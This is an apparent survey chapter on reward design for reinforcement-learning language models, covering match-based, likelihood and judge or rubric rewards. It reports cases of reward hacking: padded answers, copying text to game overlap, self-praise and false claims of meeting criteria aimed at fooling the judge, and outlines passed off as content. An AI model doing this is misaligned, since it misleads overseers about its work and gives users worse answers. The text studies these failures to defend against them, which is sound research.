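In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with each of the three rewards and tested it on three sets of questions. The table shows their average results.

| Training reward | Answers that contain the reference | Answers that match it exactly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 39.7% | 36.3% | 3.4 points |
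| Containment | 59.5% | 50.5% | 9.0 points |
| F1 | 60.6% | 53.0% | 7.6 points |

The last column gives the share of answers that include the reference along with other words, which is a rough measure of padding. It is only 1.4 points higher for containment than for F1. Song and colleagues say the containment model often wrote long responses with unnecessary information, so the small difference suggests that much of the extra text was outside the final answer, or that the F1 model also added words, though fewer. Their format rules allowed only a short answer in the answer field, which may have limited padding.

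The F1 reward also produced the longest responses overall, and the exact-match reward produced the shortest. These lengths include the reasoning and searches, so they don't show that the F1 model padded its answers. More searching may be part of why the F1 model did better.

Exact match did badly mainly on two of the three question sets, which the team attributes to its strictness. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) also criticises exact match for penalising correct answers that are worded differently.

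But Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite ranking. Their seven-billion-parameter agent matched the reference exactly on 42.2% of test questions when trained on exact match and 39.1% when trained on F1. The agent trained on exact match also had the higher F1 score.

They also found that answers were 18% longer under F1 during the first 250 training steps, with an average length of 2.85 compared with 2.42. The break-even rule predicts longer answers under F1, but the difference here is less than half a word or token.

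The main problem in the F1 runs was missing answers, not length. When training collapsed, the agent was leaving out answers, but those it still gave were about as accurate as before. A missing answer scored 0, the same as a wrong one, so the reward did not discourage the agent from leaving it out. Xu and colleagues then subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent did no search and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. Exact matches rose to 42.9%, slightly above the rate for the agent trained on exact match.

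That explanation is incomplete because exact match also gives 0 to both missing and wrong answers, yet its runs were more stable. The team didn't add the penalties to exact match, so the experiment doesn't show which reward is better when both include them.

The two studies don't establish whether exact match or F1 is the better reward. They used different optimisers, and Song and colleagues scored wrong answers −1 under exact match but 0 under F1. The evidence against recall and containment is more consistent. Three teams saw padding under such rewards, though only one measured how much harm it did.

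#### When the model writes both texts

Token F1 is much easier to exploit if the model also writes the text used for comparison. For example, *Plan Before Search* rewards agreement between the agent's sub-questions and its reasoning, up to a threshold above which more overlap earns nothing. Qian and colleagues found that without this threshold, the agent copied its sub-questions word for word into its reasoning. Training collapsed at around step 90, with the score falling from 0.6 to 0.1. With the threshold, training remained stable.

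Copying the reference answer gets a perfect F1 and adds no useless words, so neither precision nor a length penalty would prevent it. A fixed reference that the model can't see avoids this problem.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference more probable

Another approach doesn't compare the model's answer with the reference at all. The model writes its reasoning, and the training program then adds the reference answer and calculates how probable the model finds it. If x is the question, z the reasoning and a\* the reference, the reward is

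r = π(a\* | x, z) = π(a\*₁ | x, z) · π(a\*₂ | x, z, a\*₁) · …

with one factor for each token of the reference. VeriFree, a method from 2025, uses this probability as its reward.

Sampling many answers after the same reasoning and averaging their exact-match scores would give roughly this probability. The reward is therefore equivalent to exact match without the randomness of sampling a single answer. It also gives some credit when the right answer is possible but unlikely, where a sampled answer would usually score 0.

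Copying words into the output doesn't directly raise the reward, because the formula doesn't count shared words. Extra text in the reasoning affects the reward only if it changes the probability of the reference answer. Stating that answer in the reasoning usually makes it more probable, but the model has to work it out first.

Hedging between answers doesn't raise the expected reward either. Suppose that, given the evidence, the answer is 60% likely to be Madison and 40% likely to be Jefferson. If the reasoning ends with Madison and the model then writes that name with near certainty, the expected reward is about 0.6. If, after the reasoning, the model is still 60% likely to write Madison and 40% likely to write Jefferson, the expected reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

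This changes if the designer uses the logarithm of the probability. Settling on Madison with 99% confidence then has an expected reward of −1.85, compared with −0.67 for staying at 60% and 40%. The logarithm rewards honest uncertainty, which may be useful, but it also favours reasoning that doesn't reach a conclusion.

#### Weaknesses that follow from the formula

Like exact match, the reward penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. If the reasoning is right but the model would write "President Madison" instead of the reference wording 60% of the time, the reward is at most 0.4.

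Multiplying token probabilities also penalizes long references. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 50-token reference has a probability of only 0.005, and one unexpected word can reduce it much further. RLPR, another method from 2025, averages the token probabilities instead. But averaging can reward wrong reasoning. Suppose the reference is "James Madison", but the model's reasoning ends with Jefferson as the answer, so the model gives "James" a probability of 0.02. Once the program has supplied "James", the model may give "Madison" a probability of 0.8. The product is 0.016, but the average is 0.41.

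RLPR subtracts the score that the reference gets without reasoning, so that easy tokens don't earn credit, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Under GRPO this baseline cancels out, as TraceLift's does, unless the limit at 0 changes some scores or the designer also uses the result to choose training questions.

The reward can also rise because the model has memorised the reference answers, and then the reasoning may contribute nothing. Researchers could detect this by comparing the probability of the reference answer with and without the reasoning, on questions outside the training set.

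For a planner, such a reward would remove the direct incentive to pad the action list, because the program would score the reference plan, not the planner's own. For the same reason, it would not penalise a planner for continuing after its last useful action. The designer should therefore include the end-of-plan marker in the probability calculation, so that the planner earns more when its reasoning makes stopping at the right place more likely. A working plan that differs from the reference would still earn little.

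## How to use judges and rubrics when nothing can be matched or run

Some instructions, such as "get the living room ready for a toddler's visit", have no single answer to match and no goal that a program can check. Many plans would do, and the instruction doesn't define when the room is ready. A designer can then use a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge can accept a good plan that nobody anticipated, but if it also gives high scores to bad plans that look good, training will reinforce them.

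### Four ways to use a judge

The simplest option is one overall grade. The judge reads the instruction and the answer and returns a number from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. This needs no preparation, but the grades may hardly differ from one answer to the next. The prompted judge in the TraceLift experiments, for example, gave almost every sample full marks.

A designer can also give the judge a reference to compare with the answer. *PLAN-TUNING* (2025) does this with plans for solving mathematics problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash rates the similarity of the model's plan to a reference plan from 0 to 1, and a correct final answer adds 2 to the reward. On grade-school problems, this gave higher accuracy than rewarding only the answer, rising from 19.94% to 28.35% for Gemma-3-1B and from 84.27% to 86.57% for Qwen3-4B. On harder competition problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell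 from 17.68% to 15.22%.

With these weights, the reward is at most 1 for a wrong answer and at least 2 for a right one, so a plan can't make up for a wrong answer by resembling the reference. But when all four sampled responses are right, only the similarity rating separates them, and GRPO can turn a small difference in rating into a large advantage. At 84% accuracy, all four would be right in about half of all groups if every problem were equally hard. The formula has no term for extra steps, so whether they raise or lower the reward depends on the judge.

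In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, tried a version of this. The judge saw the real response and judged whether the trained model's prediction or the original model's was closer to it, giving a reward of 1 or 0. Training converged slowly because this reward carries little information and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible.

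The last option is a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each question and label every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = (w_1 · c_1 + … + w_k · c_k)/(w_1 + … + w_k)

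They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10, which did better overall. The table compares this version with simpler rewards. For each reward, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
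| One overall grade | 23.9% |
| Grade against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference did about as well as a reference without a rubric, and combining them did better than either. HealthBench also scores answers by adding up criteria, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The scores therefore show that the models learned to meet more criteria, which isn't quite the same as giving better answers. On a multiple-choice science test, which provides more independent evidence, the best rubric method beat the overall grade by up to 7% in relative terms.

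### Why adding up criteria pays for padding

Suppose the rubric for the toddler's visit has five criteria, each worth 0.2:

- The plan moves the medicines out of reach.
- It puts away small objects.
- It blocks the stairs.
- It sets out toys.
- It spreads a blanket on the floor.

The table shows scores for four plans. The unrelated steps are chores such as watering the plants and sorting the post. "Grouped" means that a plan earns 0.6 only if it meets all three safety criteria, and another 0.4 only if it meets both comfort criteria. In the last column, a plan loses 0.2 from the sum if it contains anything unrelated.

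| Plan | Sum | All-or-nothing | Grouped | Sum with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three safety steps | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Everything except the medicines, plus six unrelated steps | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All five steps, plus six unrelated steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| All five steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the scores are summed, the plan that leaves medicines within a toddler's reach beats the plan that makes the room safe. Its points for the blanket and the toys make up for those it misses on the medicines, and it loses none for the six unrelated steps.

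Scoring a plan by the share of rubric items it satisfies is recall with the rubric as the reference, and recall is the reward that led the critique-writing model to pad. The break-even probability for an extra step is therefore 0, so a step with any chance of satisfying another item raises the expected score.

Unequal weights solve only part of the problem. If the medicines criterion had a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1, the safe plan would score 0.78 and the unsafe one 0.44. But plans would still lose no points for unrelated steps.

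Real rubrics can reward extra text directly. One sample rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, for a question about the solubility of boric acid, gives 2 points for additional examples or detail, while its only pitfall has a weight of −1.

### Judge errors and rubric gaps

A high rubric score can be misleading because the judge credits criteria the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

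To find the training judge's errors, they had three frontier models grade the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

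Both judges made similar kinds of errors. The most common, at 32.9%, was crediting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. Accepting an answer because it was on the right topic accounted for another 21.1%. Splitting compound criteria might prevent some of these errors, but if the reward adds up the criteria scores, it also lets the model earn points for meeting only one of the two requirements.

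A stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. The three frontier models compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 suggest why. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell slightly. The answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

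These patterns fit the padding explanation but don't prove it, because the team didn't train on a rubric with a different balance. They also ran each setup only once, and the judges without a rubric were still language models. Designers can still use the comparison as a test. If a stronger judge with the same rubric gives a much lower score, the training judge is making mistakes. If the two scores are close but judges without the rubric prefer the original model, the rubric probably has gaps.

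Running three frontier judges throughout training is expensive, so the team also developed a cheaper check. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the three judges' rubric score peaked. A designer can use this check to decide when to stop training with a weak judge. It is less useful for finding gaps in the rubric, because it tracks a score based on the same rubric.

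### Testing whether length causes the harm

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it to how the reward combines criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on rubrics written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

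Training on a summed reward raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text.

The obvious explanation is length, so the researchers halved the response limit and trained again. They also kept the criteria but changed how the judge combined them. Their own method, ProRubric, is explained below.

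| Medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one grade for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. Reweighting the sum didn't help, and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model helped only because it kept the model from learning.

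The length control doesn't show what would happen at the original length, because answers 42% shorter than ones four times the original length are still more than twice as long as the original. ProRubric is better evidence against length as the main cause. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, probably longer than those from the run with half the limit, yet they scored almost ten points higher on appropriateness. Length still does some harm, since the part of the score that measures redundancy fell by 25 to 38 points when the researchers added relevant but unrequested material to the original model's answers.

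They also found a way to detect the problem before training, similar to the one-more-action test. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, recommending a needless high-risk test added 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the last two effects are too small to distinguish from noise. A model could therefore drop the key advice and still raise its reward by naming one extra item.

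#### Grouping the criteria

ProRubric uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. For a medical question, these might cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's full weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care, that removes all credit for that group.

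With grouping, the planner gains most from an extra item when it finishes a nearly complete group. In the toddler example, meeting one safety criterion always earns 0.2 under the sum. Under grouping, it earns 0.6 multiplied by the probability that the plan meets the other two, so the expected gain is 0.15 if those have a 50% chance each and 0.49 if they have a 90% chance each.

Under ProRubric's reward, naming an item added 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and the needless test subtracted 5.8. But the reward still adds up the groups' scores, so a planner can neglect one group and make up for it in another.

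The result is weaker than the title suggests. ProRubric still scored far below the original model's 54.1 on appropriateness, and its answers were more than three times as long. In science, grouping criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the full method. ProRubric did slightly worse than the sum on ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions where breadth is part of the goal. On writing tasks, training on a sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers don't know why.

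Supervised fine-tuning also did surprisingly well. A model trained to imitate the answers released with the medical rubrics scored 66.3 on appropriateness, far above any rubric-trained model in the table, with similar coverage. However, it lost accuracy on a medical exam and a science test. As with BLEU, imitating good answers is worth trying first.

### A very short answer can also meet every criterion

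Gaming a rubric doesn't always make answers longer. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write synthetic scientific abstracts with eight requested attributes, such as research area, organism and type of experiment. Another model identified each abstract's attributes, and the reward was the share that matched the request.

The model learned to write one-sentence summaries. One of them, a 16-word sentence about larval synaptic plasticity and spatial memory in fruit flies, matched all eight attributes. Real abstracts in the dataset average about 300 tokens. The attribute score rose during training while the texts became much less like real abstracts.

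Here each attribute has only one right value. Once a sentence conveys all eight, more text can't raise the score and might lower it by suggesting a different value. The rubric also had no criterion that required a full abstract. A length penalty would have made this problem worse, and a minimum length might have encouraged filler, as it did in the chart models.

Hu and colleagues added a supervised objective instead. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled several abstracts for each request from the model and kept the one with the best attribute score. They then trained the model to imitate these abstracts while it also learned from the reward. The weight on imitation started high and gradually fell. This model matched attributes about as well as the one trained on the reward alone, and its abstracts stayed close to real ones. Combining imitation with a ROUGE reward fixed the news summariser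 in a similar way.

### When the answer claims to meet the criteria

A model can also persuade the judge without supplying the required content. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model trained on science questions. The model first imitated answers from a stronger model that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the score. It then trained on the rubric reward, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

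One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The model wrote that it had derived the formula, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. This answer got a perfect score. Another model's answer, which gave actual formulas, scored 0.648.

By step 600, a search for typical phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses as possible cases. The researchers regraded these with the same judge, but told it to give no credit for claims of correctness and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The average score for all 4,096 responses fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A program then removed credit where a quotation did not appear in the answer, was only a heading, or only asked for the content, which lowered the average to 0.40.

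The original scores also no longer provided much training signal, since all eight responses received a perfect rubric score on 41.2% of the prompts.

A second model, trained without the instruction to maximise the score, used a different shortcut. It wrote outlines containing instructions such as "provide a quantitative example" or "discuss the performance implications" instead of the example or discussion itself. Regrading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

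Requiring quotations is therefore a good way to detect empty claims. However, Wang and colleagues used it only to regrade answers, so they don't show how well it works as a training reward. A quotation proves that the answer contains the text, but not that the text is true or useful. The requirement also doesn't penalize unrelated material, and a longer answer contains more text to quote.

Their own training method, in which the model learns from the stronger model's word probabilities on its own drafts, seemed to avoid the problem, since its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the phrase search flagged just 1.7% of its responses, and only flagged responses got a second grade, so the score could hardly have changed. In a separate test on new science questions, a different judge checked every answer for evidence. With a three-billion-parameter model, the new method scored 0.735 and the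 older one 0.682. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.829 and 0.815. These results also support the new method, but the difference is much smaller than in the first test.

#### Criteria against self-praise

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, saw similar behaviour when they trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow detailed instructions. The model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, without breaking off in the last sentence.

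In the example He and colleagues print, the task is to write five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the extra criteria writes five jokes. The model trained without them follows each joke with an explanation of how it meets the requirements, then revises one joke and prints the whole set again. He and colleagues say the criteria fully address the problem, but they support this with examples instead of counts. They also trained their judge on human gradings, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728 and made it harder to fool.

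The two criteria have a strong effect here because a response scores 1 only if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single line of self-praise can reduce the reward to 0. If the reward were the average of ten criteria, the same line would lower it by 0.1, and the model might make up for that by misleading the judge about two others.

### All-or-nothing scoring

He and colleagues compared this all-or-nothing reward with a fractional reward, the share of criteria met, and with an equal mix of the two. The overall score on their benchmark rose from 51.4% before training to 58.1% with all-or-nothing, 55.7% with the mix and 53.6% with the fractional reward. The 55.7% is doubtful, because the mix's three category scores average 52.8%. The fractional reward did best on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 64.4% against 56.4% for all-or-nothing.

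The benchmark counts a response only if it meets every criterion, so it favours a model trained on that rule. The result is most relevant to tasks where one missed requirement spoils the answer, as with the toddler and the medicines.

All-or-nothing scoring works only if the model sometimes gets everything right. Suppose there are eight criteria and the model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently. It earns a reward 43% of the time. At 50% per criterion, it succeeds once in 256 attempts, and about 97% of groups of eight responses contain no success at all. The ProRubric experiments showed the same difficulty when the researchers merged all the groups of criteria into one. In about two thirds of the sampled sets of responses, every response received the same reward. Appropriateness stayed the same, but coverage was 1.5 points lower. Scoring criteria in groups is a reasonable compromise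 when the model rarely meets all of them.

Neither method penalises a plan for including unrelated steps once it meets all the criteria.

### Explicit penalties

A criterion with a negative weight can penalise unrelated content, but the evidence that such criteria help is mixed. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make. Removing ProRubric's failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a small difference given how much the runs varied.

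Designers can penalize padding without predicting specific mistakes. The judge can mark each step of a plan as relevant or not, and the reward can subtract a fixed amount for each irrelevant one. In the toddler example, a penalty of 0.05 per irrelevant step raises the break-even probability from 0 to 0.2, because a step that meets another criterion with probability q gains 0.2q and loses 0.05(1 − q) on average. A single penalty for the whole plan, like the one in the table of four plans, is weaker because irrelevant steps after the first don't lower the score further.

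This calculation assumes that the judge can recognise irrelevant steps. If the judge accepts any step on the right topic, a planner can pad its plan with steps that only sound relevant, such as checking the toys twice.

### Mixing in rule-based checks

Programs can check some requirements even when they can't check the whole answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* combines a judge with program checks. The judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the rubric reward is five times the average, so it runs from 5 to 25. For part of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives a rule reward of 25 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The team combines the rubric and rule rewards at a ratio of 9 to 1.

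If that ratio is a weighted sum, failing the program's check loses 2.5 points, which a 0.56 increase in the judge's average rating would offset. A model that can inflate the judge's ratings could therefore still gain from a wrong prediction. The check is most useful when the judge gives all the responses to a prompt nearly the same rating, because the check then determines which ones training reinforces.

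The model did learn to write self-praise aimed at the judge, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". In response, the team tied part of the reward to the rule-based checks, which praise can't influence. They had the judge look for an exact match wherever the right output was predictable, so praise there earned nothing. They also used a program to extract only the predicted output for grading, so the judge never saw praise in the model's reasoning.

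The team reports that the combined reward trained stably. This is evidence for the mixture as a whole, but not for the 9-to-1 ratio or any one of the three measures. A designer could start with a larger share for the rules and lower it only if the model does poorly on qualities that a program can't check. For a planner, a program can check that every action is on the allowed list, count the steps and find exact duplicates, so the judge only has to decide whether the steps make sense.
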